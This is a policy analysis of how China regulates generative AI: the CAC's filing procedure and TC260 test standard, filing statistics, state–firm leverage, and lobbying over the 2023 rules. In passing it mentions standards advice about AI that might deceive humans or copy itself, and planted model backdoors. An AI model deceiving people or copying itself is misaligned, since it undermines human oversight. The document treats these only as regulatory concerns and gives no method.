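A regulator also has to find out what a model can do, and the developer knows far more about that. The developer has the training records, its own test results and the model itself, often months before anyone else. In *High Wire*, Zhang describes the CAC as short of capacity and resources compared with MIIT and the NDRC. Yukyung Yeo, in a review for *Pacific Affairs*, finds this paradoxical in an agency so close to the party. But the CAC could have political power over a company and still lack the technical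 skill to test its models.

The state is trying to learn more about AI models. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had started building their own benchmark for evaluating them. Chen mentions concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so the benchmark may not help much with severe risks.

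### Leverage without a court case

The closeness between the state and the firms could also help regulators enforce the rules. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports that Zhang herself considers the relationship more symbiotic than adversarial. A company that needs state capital, scarce computing power and permission to launch has good reasons to do what officials ask. Officials could delay its filing or stock market listing, or give subsidised computing to a rival, without going to court.

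Alibaba's case shows how strong informal pressure can be. Zhang recalled in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *How China Regulates Tech*) that on Christmas Eve 2020 the market regulator posted a single sentence saying it was investigating the company. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. That loss was more than 35 times the fine the regulator announced the following April, and the shares rose after that announcement.

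DeepSeek has no listed shares yet, but officials have found other ways to control it. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened its potential investors and that some employees had surrendered their passports.

Firms may even comply before anyone asks. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* describes how the crackdown led older platforms to adjust their business to state priorities in advance, while the newer AI companies have been "policy-native" from the start. If safety became a clear priority, such firms would probably adopt it quickly. For now, the same habit could make them less safe. Singer and Sheehan note that developers used to have wide latitude over frontier safety and may now hesitate to depart from the party's implicit norms. A cautious firm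 might therefore do less testing than it would have done on its own.

Officials have this leverage, but they still have to want to use it. The bargain also makes the heaviest threats hard to believe. Cutting off DeepSeek's computing power would damage the state's own plans, and Liang Wenfeng surely knows that. A threat to delay one model's release by six weeks for testing is much more believable, so leverage probably works best when the threats are small. Officials also tend to use it privately. An official who quietly persuades one developer to run more tests has not created a binding rule, and the official's successor can drop the request.

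A few important firms should be easier to supervise than many. When Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models in 2026, the companies at the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Regulators who deal with the same few engineers every month can learn what normal test results look like and notice when something is missing. But they can also adopt the company's view, especially if they hope to work there. According to Zhang, people increasingly move between the regulators and the big technology firms.

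Better relations might also make firms more honest. During the crackdown, a company that admitted a fault gave evidence to agencies that were looking for cases. A company that expects a warning and time to fix the problem has less to fear from reporting that its model helped a tester write malware. This is a conjecture, and it holds only if hiding a fault leaves a company worse off than admitting it. If regulators punish neither, the company gains nothing by reporting. So even with trust, regulators need a binding rule with a penalty for concealment that firms take seriously.

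### The dynamic pyramid

Even an honest report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Zhang's general model of Chinese regulation, the "dynamic pyramid", gives reasons to expect that it often won't. The model has three features, which she calls hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Policymakers sit at the top of a hierarchy, above regulators, firms and the public. Regulators answer to those above them and face few checks from courts. While the leaders favour an industry, regulators do too little because acting against it is risky for officials. Once the leaders turn against the industry, officials who hold back are at risk, so regulators do too much, both to show loyalty and to stop other agencies from taking over their responsibilities. The leaders are late to change course because bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up to them.

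Volatility is the resulting swing from lax to harsh enforcement and back. Fragility refers to the consequences. Years of inaction make the problem worse, and the sudden crackdown then frightens investors, so the government has to retreat.

The platform companies went through a full cycle of lax regulation, crackdown and loosening. Zhang estimates that the crackdown lasted about 18 months. She said in 2024 that AI was at the very start of the cycle, and she told Hendrix that she expected lax rules "until something really bad happened".

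The effect of fragility on the next round of regulation is less clear. Yeo reads the book as describing a feedback loop in which lost market confidence becomes a justification for more state intervention. But Zhang told The Wire China that the memory of the crackdown was, at that point, making regulators more reluctant to act. Her example was a December 2023 draft rule on video games, which badly frightened investors even though lawyers had already seen earlier drafts. The softer treatment of technology firms since 2022 fits Zhang's view better. If she is right, officials will hesitate to delay a model from a listed company like Zhipu.

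The model's main weakness is that it doesn't predict when enforcement will shift from lax to strict. Almost any enforcement record fits it, since lax enforcement looks like the start of the cycle and a crackdown looks like the middle. Yeo calls the conditions for such a shift a key question for future research.

### Technological confidence and economic growth

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras and trace China's AI policy to how confident the leaders are in the country's technology and how well the economy is doing. Beijing tightens control when both are strong and loosens it when the technology lags and the economy struggles.

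| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go (2017 to early 2020) | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, very little regulation |
| Crackdown (2020 to late 2022) | High, with a lead in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | CAC dominant; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up (late 2022 to early 2025) | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of about 3% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; plans for a general AI law delayed; NDRC gains influence |
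| Crossroads (since early 2025) | High again after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in early 2025 | Labelling rules and company safety pledges; direction unsettled |

The two drivers, technological strength and economic growth, now conflict because Chinese AI looks strong while the economy does not. Singer and Sheehan call this the first such split since 2017, but their own figures suggest an earlier one in the Go-Go era, when the economy grew at a healthy rate while the technology lagged. Policy then followed the technology rather than the economy. If that happens again, DeepSeek's success should bring more control despite the weak economy. However, this is only one earlier case, and the leaders may have considered that era's 6.5% growth slow.

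China's economy is still weak. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that 30% of the country's industrial firms ran at a loss in 2025. But the leading AI developers are no longer short of money, as DeepSeek's funding rounds show, so the weak economy may restrain AI regulators less than it did in 2023.

In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This tightening fits Singer and Sheehan's account, but export controls keep technology in the country and don't require anyone to test whether it is safe. The last time Beijing felt confident, it mostly wrote rules about content, so more control could easily leave the severe risks unchanged.

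Still, those risks are getting more attention. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a new standards roadmap showed growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. In July 2026 Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). Regulators in Zhang's pyramid wait for this kind of statement from the top. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Xi also praised openness in the same speech, so officials who don't want to act can cite it as well.

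### What would happen after a serious accident?

Suppose criminals used a Chinese model to shut down several hospitals. On Zhang's account, Beijing would respond late and then overreact. New rules would come quickly, because Chinese enforcement campaigns usually begin with them. In November 2020 regulators published draft rules on online lending the day before they stopped Ant's listing, and draft antitrust guidelines for platforms about a week later. Other agencies would then join in, and firms that had nothing to do with the attack would suffer. This might well produce binding safety duties, but officials would have written them in a hurry and might stop enforcing them once investors fled.

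Singer and Sheehan say that fears for domestic stability could shift the balance towards control, but they don't forecast how Beijing would respond to an accident. Their two drivers imply that much would depend on when it happened. If Chinese AI looked strong and the economy was recovering, Beijing could impose strict rules and keep them in place. In a slump, or with American models pulling ahead, it would be more likely to punish the firm responsible and spare the others.

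A calmer outcome is also possible. Compliance Week expects Beijing to extend its existing filing system when China gets its own equivalent of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. That would require no accident, only a Chinese model strong enough to worry officials. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of Z.ai predicted such a model by the end of 2026. An accident would also have to be large to set off Zhang's cycle. After the collision in Wuhan, Baidu faced new questions about safety and insurance, but not a crackdown.

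Zhang and S. Alex Yang have said that the United States and China should respond to Mythos by putting AI risk reduction "at the top of their agenda", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

### Signs to look for

Some events would favour one side of the argument over the other.

| | The bargain weakens enforcement | The bargain strengthens enforcement |
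|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Only small firms and individuals pay | A champion pays for ignoring or hiding a severe risk |
| Launches | Champions release models on schedule, whatever the tests found | Officials hold back a champion's model for reasons other than content |
| Drafts | Safety duties become vague or voluntary in the final text | The duties survive, perhaps in clearer wording |
| Testing | Regulators accept the developer's own results | Regulators run their own tests or send in outsiders |
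| Incidents | The public hears of them from leaks or foreign researchers | Firms report them, and regulators publish some |
| Bad economic news | Enforcement stops | Enforcement continues |

Several of these signs are hard to interpret. For example, a softer final text could mean that regulators dropped a requirement no developer could meet, such as the 2023 draft's provision that training data be truthful and accurate.

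Delayed launches are probably the best evidence, because a delay deprives both the company and the state of something they want. But outsiders would need to know the reason for the delay. In 2025 Singer and Sheehan wrote that DeepSeek's R2 model might be late because the company couldn't get enough advanced chips. A delay imposed by a regulator would have looked much the same from outside.

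## Is the filing system a licence or a formality?

If Chinese regulators held back a champion's chatbot, they would most likely do it through the filing system. The system has two main procedures, one for algorithms and one for generative AI. Chinese law calls both *bei'an*, or filing, which suggests leaving papers with an office for its records. That fairly describes the algorithm procedure, but under the generative AI procedure, officials can test a model before the public can use it and withhold a filing number until they are satisfied.

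### Algorithm filing

The older procedure comes from the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover software that picks videos for a feed, ranks search results or assigns jobs to delivery drivers. Article 24 gives a company ten working days after launch to report its name, the kind of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. The company also submits a self-assessment and the description it plans to publish.

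In January 2023 the filing requirement expanded to cover "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, pictures, sound or video. Both the company offering such a service and the company supplying the technology must file, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Baidu, for example, has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for its app and website and one for the products it sells to businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 about guiding AI companies through filing.

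The filing deadline falls after launch, which would make no sense for a licence, and the published filings contain very little. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives the example of Weibo's "hot search" list. Its entry describes a formula that anyone could have guessed, which adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate.

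The CAC sees more than the public does. Companies have to list the data sets they trained on, state whether the algorithm uses personal or biometric information, and upload the self-assessment. They don't appear to hand over any code. It is unclear how much officials could do with what they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to help the CAC understand them.

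### Generative AI filing

On paper, the Interim Measures of 2023 added almost nothing to the filing system. Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a vague phrase that in practice covers nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. Read literally, the article would let a company launch a chatbot and do the paperwork the following week.

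The CAC instead built a separate and much harder procedure, which Chinese lawyers call large model filing. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of them told Bit Wise. The steps appear in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the website of the city of Guangzhou's industry bureau:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and gets the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a security report. It also prepares a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, its rules for labelling training data, a user agreement and a privacy policy.
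3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, some with the company's content filters switched on and some with them off.
4. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it, or corrects the papers, and submits again.
5. The central CAC reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical review.
6. If the central CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to file again.

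The requirement to provide unfiltered accounts is clever because it lets officials see what the model itself produces. In the public version, a separate program can delete bad answers and make the chatbot look well behaved.

It is unclear who runs the tests. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced them to other institutions, which they didn't name. Some sources reported that provincial offices run tests, while others said they only forward documents, and both may be true in different provinces. Accounts also differ on how the two filings fit together. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, write that the generative part of a product needs only the generative AI filing, while its search and ranking algorithms need the older one. Sabio, in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with filings, says that a generative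 service may need both.

Developers whose applications only send users' questions to a model that someone else has already filed can take a lighter route. They register with the local CAC office, and the Guangzhou guide exempts them from submitting a security assessment. According to Sabio, a company generally needs the full filing if it hosts an open-source model on its own servers or alters the model's weights.

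### What the standard tests

The standards committee TC260 wrote the tests down in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on that document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports the filing work, and a company that ignored it would have a hard time getting a filing number.

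Both documents list the same 31 risks. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups below and at least 20 for each of the others.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 9% |
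| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | 4% |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 100% |

The company decides how to divide the other 870 questions. It then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one sample and software checks another, and the pass mark is the same for both.

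The company also runs two tests of the model's refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another 300 that it should.

Suppose a company puts a new chatbot through these tests. Reviewers find 940 clean answers in 1,000 (94%), and the software finds 92%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions (96%), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 permitted ones (6%), so it fails for refusing too many permitted questions. After the engineers loosen it, it refuses only 12 permitted questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 forbidden ones (94%) and fails again. To pass, it has to refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and at most 15 permitted ones.

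The limit on refusals means that companies cannot censor a chatbot the easy way, by making it say nothing about politics. The questions it has to answer must cover 13 topics, nine of which concern China, including its political system, its history and its heroic martyrs.

The pass marks are loose. If a risk such as inciting separatism has the minimum of 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. In the test of forbidden questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 in a bank of 500 would supply about 12 of the 300 sampled, and the chatbot is allowed 15 mistakes. So a model could fail every question about separatism and still get a passing score. No CAC official would let such a model through, which suggests that the officials' own test questions matter more than the company's score. Outsiders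 don't know what those questions are. The 2024 document also allowed a company to report that it had missed a requirement, if it explained why and how it planned to comply.

### Politics and severe misuse

The political share of the test depends on which risks count as political. The group named after socialist core values includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also pornography and the promotion of terrorism. It makes up 35% of the minimum number of questions in the main bank and 47% of the minimum number that the model should refuse. It also makes up 64% of the minimum number of blocked keywords, because the standard requires at least 200 for each of the group's eight risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for other risks.

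The standard reserves no questions for severe misuse, and none of its 31 risks is about cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A question about making nerve gas could come under national security, terrorism, harm to health or the catch-all category for illegal content, and a careful company might well include one, but the standard doesn't require it.

Even a good set of such questions would show only whether a chatbot turns down a plain request. It would not show how much the model could help someone who had got around its refusals, which is what a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to measure. Officials with an unfiltered account could attempt such a test, but everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected them to concentrate on content.

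In general provisions issued in 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to focus on risks such as writing malware and creating biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice. The 2025 national standard has no general provisions chapter, and the warning does not appear in its requirements or its list of risks.

Dropping one sentence that nobody could enforce probably changed little in practice, and the committee may have decided that the subject belonged in a different document. The new standard is stricter about the security of the model itself. Companies must now inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker, but a model without a backdoor can still help its user break into a hospital's network.

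### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes a new notice every couple of months, so the totals are easy to follow.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 117 | |
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
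| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The April 2024 figure is from Sabio and the August one is from Bit Wise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the end-of-2025 totals and the year's additions, and subtracting the additions from the totals gives the figures for 2024. The two mid-2025 figures come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025).

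The totals for 2026 add up. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC announced 48 new services for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 for March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) lists 120 for May and June, which brings the total from 748 to the reported 988. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August figures, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

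In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 services, more than in the whole of 2025. Few of these can be frontier models. The list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE, but also Apple's on-device AI features and a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars. The assistant runs on a model from ByteDance's Douyin, so the list contains more services than distinct models.

This growth doesn't show that nearly everyone passes, because the CAC publishes only successes. Its notices omit how many companies applied, gave up or are still waiting, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. Failure is also hard to define. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. A company that has been stuck making corrections for a year is absent from the list, as is one that never applied.

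Comparing completed filings with the total number of models doesn't solve the problem. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% had completed a filing. But 60 of these came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the rate for the rest would be about 56%, and the other 44% would still include models from companies that were waiting, had given up or sold only to other businesses.

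### Registration or licence?

Zhang and Sheehan describe the generative AI procedure in nearly opposite ways. Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had come to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise compared the two passages and then asked lawyers who had been through the process.

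Their accounts mostly support Sheehan. Unlike a registration, which only records an activity, a licence lets an official prevent it from starting. The lawyers described officials who get access to the model before launch, send it back for more training, sometimes several times, and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. The interviews are from 2024, but the Guangzhou guide describes the same sequence, and in August 2026 Sabio was still warning clients to expect repeated testing and a wait of several months.

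Officials themselves have described filing as an approval, which a product would not need if it only had to be registered. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes the Mercedes assistant as "approved for operation" after the city recommended it and several national authorities reviewed it.

Zhang's description fits part of the system. Applications that call a filed model are registered locally, without a security assessment. By October 2026 there were 955 of these, nearly as many as full filings. Algorithm filing is also largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources. But the developers of China's most capable models have to go through the demanding procedure when they offer those models to the public, and it works as a licence for them.

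The filing system is in effect a licence, but it lacks a licence's legal protections. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry or a body like the CAC to create a licence through its own measures, which may be why the CAC has kept the word "filing". The same law entitles licence applicants to a decision within a fixed time and to reasons for a refusal. Companies in the filing process can count on neither, and Sabio notes that no processing time is guaranteed anywhere in the country.

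This vagueness matters more to the bargain between the state and its champions than what the system is called. The CAC could clear one developer's model in three weeks and keep a rival's in corrections for six months, and the published list would look normal. It could also start requiring a test for cyberattack skills without amending any rule. The CAC can clearly hold back a champion's chatbot, but the lawyers' accounts include no case in which officials did so to address a severe risk.

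The CAC has mostly been under pressure to process filings faster. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency couldn't keep up with applications and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large model filing and lower its cost for companies. The registration route has since taken hundreds of applications out of the queue, though it sorts them by who runs the model rather than by how dangerous it is. Full filings have also kept increasing, reaching 133 in September and October 2026, or more than two a day. Either the CAC and its contractors have become much more efficient, or they are spending less time on each model.

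### What never goes through the procedure

The filing duty begins only when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer can generally train a model, test it and use it internally without filing, as Sabio confirms. That timing makes sense if the concern is what a chatbot might tell millions of citizens, but much less if it is loss of control or theft, because a dangerous model poses those risks from the day it exists, which may be months before launch.

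It is not always clear whether developers must file services meant for businesses. The national standard counts access through a programming interface as a way of providing a service, so a developer that sells such access to any customer who wants it should expect to file. A system built for a single corporate client may not count as public. But Bit Wise heard from industry insiders that officials read the word "public" broadly and had applied it to some products meant only for business customers. Consumer products still face significantly higher hurdles, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may therefore turn to business customers, or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

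Downloaded weights also largely escape the filing requirement. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model as a public service in China needs the full filing, but a person who downloads the weights and uses them privately files nothing. The standard's definition of a provider mentions interactive and programmable interfaces, and does not clearly cover a developer that only posts the weights for download. The CAC can suspend the services DeepSeek has filed, but that would not affect copies already on other people's computers.

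Updates are a less obvious gap. Developers release new versions every few months, and an update can change what a model can do. The standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update and keep the records, but it doesn't require officials to test the model again. In the two months to the end of October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported a change in the filed details of only one service. More than a thousand were on the list, and surely more than one had improved. Regulators may deal with updates privately, since Bit Wise found that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch. Some updates might also appear as new filings, if a company names each version as a separate service. Unless updates are reviewed in one of these ways, the model people are using can be quite different from the one officials tested.

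### Cities that count filings as achievements

The provincial office that first tests a model belongs to a government that would like the model to succeed. Beijing has more filed models than any other city, and its leaders boast about it. Mayor Yin Yong included the ranking in his annual work report in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). The same month, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's total at more than 200, or 30% of the national total. That share looks a little high, since 200 out of the CAC's 748 is 27%.

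Beijing has also made filing faster. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials at a February 2026 press conference said one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average time from four months to two. They said the guidance had helped 54 models complete filing. They also celebrated the stock market listings of Zhipu and the chip designer Moore Threads.

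Beijing could have halved the wait without making the tests easier. Sabio names a mismatch between the paperwork and the product as a common cause of delay, and officials can prevent that by explaining the forms properly. To tell whether the tests got easier, one would need to know how often Beijing's testers sent models back before and after the scheme began. Beijing has published the average time and the number of successes, which make the city look good to investors.

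The second review limits how much a friendly city can do. A province can recommend a model, but only the central CAC can issue the filing number, and a provincial office that repeatedly recommended bad models would embarrass itself. This check works best for political content, which the centre cares about and knows how to test. If a provincial office had doubts about a model's ability to write malware, the standard wouldn't require it to look further, and its own city government would want a quick filing.

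There is less evidence that cities pay for filings. Shanghai offers AI developers vouchers towards computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The notice's description of what the vouchers support does not mention filing. The vouchers still give the city a stake in whether a filing succeeds, because a model it has helped fund earns nothing from the Chinese public until it has a filing number.

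## How far do firms shape the rules before they bind?

A company can try to change a rule while officials are still writing it, but once its chatbot is stuck in the filing queue, the company can only change the chatbot. Chinese regulators usually publish a draft, collect comments and then issue a final text, so anyone can see which duties got weaker between the two versions. It is much harder to find out who asked for a change and why officials agreed.

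### How the CAC writes a rule

Much of what outsiders know about how China drafts its AI regulations comes from *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), which draws on conversations with some of the advisers involved. A bureau inside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes a first version and sends it to the agency's other bureaus, then to other ministries. The public sees a draft only after that, and the ministries review it again after the comment period. Because its own AI expertise is limited, the CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. They come from universities, think tanks and companies, and the CAC asks some of them to write parts of the text.

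A published draft may therefore already contain things that companies wanted. The best documented example is the term "deep synthesis". In early 2020 the authorities were planning to regulate "deepfakes". That May, Tencent's in-house policy institute published a report that called the word unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that Chinese state media had never used. The CAC's draft of January 2022 was about deep synthesis. Sheehan couldn't establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent may have come to regret proposing it, because the report described so many uses of the technology that it may have encouraged regulators to cover AI-written text and image enhancement too, when their main worry had been face swaps.

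Journalists and regulators also influence the rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers, and advisers told Sheehan that the idea came from a 2020 magazine exposé. Consultation can also make a rule stricter. The final version of the same rules added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which Sheehan attributes to the market regulator. The regulator co-signed that version in the year it fined Alibaba and Meituan.

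### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final Interim Measures followed in July. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* counts the Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the agency's history. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

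| Subject | Draft (April 2023) | Final text (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Faults | Retrain the model within three months so that forbidden content doesn't recur | Act promptly, correct the model and report to regulators |
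| Penalties where no statute applies | Warnings; in serious cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings; in serious cases, suspension |
| Research and internal use | Not mentioned as an exception | Exempt unless the public can use the service |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that can influence public opinion |
| Misuse by users | Cut off users who break the law or social ethics, for example by writing malware | Act against illegal use, keep records and report it |
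| Development | One article supporting innovation | Three articles, promising "tolerant and cautious" regulation, shared computing power and more public data |

The draft's accuracy clauses, which would have required every answer to be true, had to change. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reports that industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether the requirement was feasible, and MERICS reports that Chinese AI experts wanted major revisions. The standard that later filled in the details lets a model pass if 90% of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks.

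Removing the three-month deadline gave companies only partial relief. Angela Zhang calls the removal relief from a potentially immense burden, because retraining a large model is so expensive. But the final text still mentions retraining, and it requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities. Under the draft, a company would have had three months to fix a fault without telling the regulator. However, the duty to fix faults now covers only illegal content, so an innocent factual mistake no longer triggers it.

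The fine was hardly worth lobbying against. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, and Didi's fine was about 80,000 times as large. It also applied only where no statute did. Providers still face penalties under the data and cybersecurity statutes, which lawmakers can change without amending the Interim Measures, as they did when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Regulators also kept the power to suspend a service, and a week's suspension would cost ByteDance or DeepSeek far more than the fine.

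The exemption for research and internal use matters most for frontier safety, because it leaves a developer's unreleased models outside the rules. Zhang calls it "extremely important", and MERICS also puts it first among the changes. But it may not have been a concession. In the usual English translation, the draft applies to both research and development and public services. Sun and Zeng think this is a mistranslation, and that the draft applied to research and development only when it led to a public service. The Chinese sentence supports them. The draft did leave "the public" undefined, so a bank that licensed a chatbot for its own staff couldn't have been sure whether the draft covered it. If Sun and Zeng are right, the final text mostly clarified an existing boundary.

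Beijing also had its own reasons to want that boundary. It was promoting generative AI in drug discovery, factories and courts, where the CAC's worries about public opinion hardly apply. The same article of the final text also allows separate rules on news, publishing and film, which could be tighter, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023).

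Of the changes, the one to the security assessment most closely matches a known request. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessment to services that could sway public opinion, and the final text does so. Officials then counted nearly every public chatbot as such a service, so the developers of large models gained little.

The draft's article on misuse gave malware as an example, which was the closest either text came to a frontier safety concern. The final version drops the example, but writing malware to attack others is illegal anyway, and providers now have to keep records and report such use. Regulators may also have gained better access to the models. Sun and Zeng's later comparison of the two texts, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, reads the article on inspections as entitling officials to the training data and algorithms themselves,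 where the draft required only descriptions. Any concessions the companies won in 2023 did not come at the expense of rules on severe risks, because the draft contained almost none.

### Who asked for the changes?

Sun and Zeng think that several changes to the draft came from feedback by companies, legal experts and research institutes affiliated with bodies such as MIIT. The companies they name are Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk. They base this on public statements about the draft that resemble the final text, and they say only that the feedback "appears" to have had an effect.

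In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan are more definite, writing that major technology companies, "particularly Baidu", quietly lobbied to soften the draft. Baidu had a motive, as it had released its ERNIE Bot to invited users a month earlier. But the paper's footnote for the lobbying claim cites only a *Wall Street Journal* report on the ERNIE launch, dated 16 March 2023. That was almost four weeks before the draft came out, so the report can't be evidence of lobbying over it. Singer and Sheehan may well know more from their own contacts, but the most specific lobbying claim about these rules has no published source to support it.

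The evidence for other ministries' influence is better. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final text. That is fairly normal for CAC rules, but the NDRC had signed neither of the agency's two earlier AI regulations. This time its name came second, after the CAC's, and Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures reflects a ministry's influence. Zhang also sees the text as a compromise after hard bargaining inside the government, in which supporters of AI development prevailed.

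The timing fits that explanation. Comments closed on 10 May 2023, and the CAC gave its internal approval on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng. That left only 13 days to read the comments and rewrite the regulation. The seven agencies issued it seven weeks after the approval. Either the CAC had begun revising the text before all the comments were in, or much of the change came after that approval, when the other ministries had more say than the public. Companies could have influenced either stage through officials they knew, but no one has documented that they did.

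Haste would also explain much of this. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as "a makeshift effort" to assert control over what chatbots produced. Sheehan infers that the CAC's cybersecurity bureau wrote the draft, whereas its legal bureau had written the two earlier AI rules.

Companies have succeeded with this kind of lobbying before. The first draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, and Zhang reports that most were dropped after technology firms lobbied intensively. In September 2023 the CAC proposed easing its rules on sending data abroad because businesses and investors had complained. The relief applied to businesses in general, so a weak economy can lead the CAC to relax its rules even when no state champion is involved.

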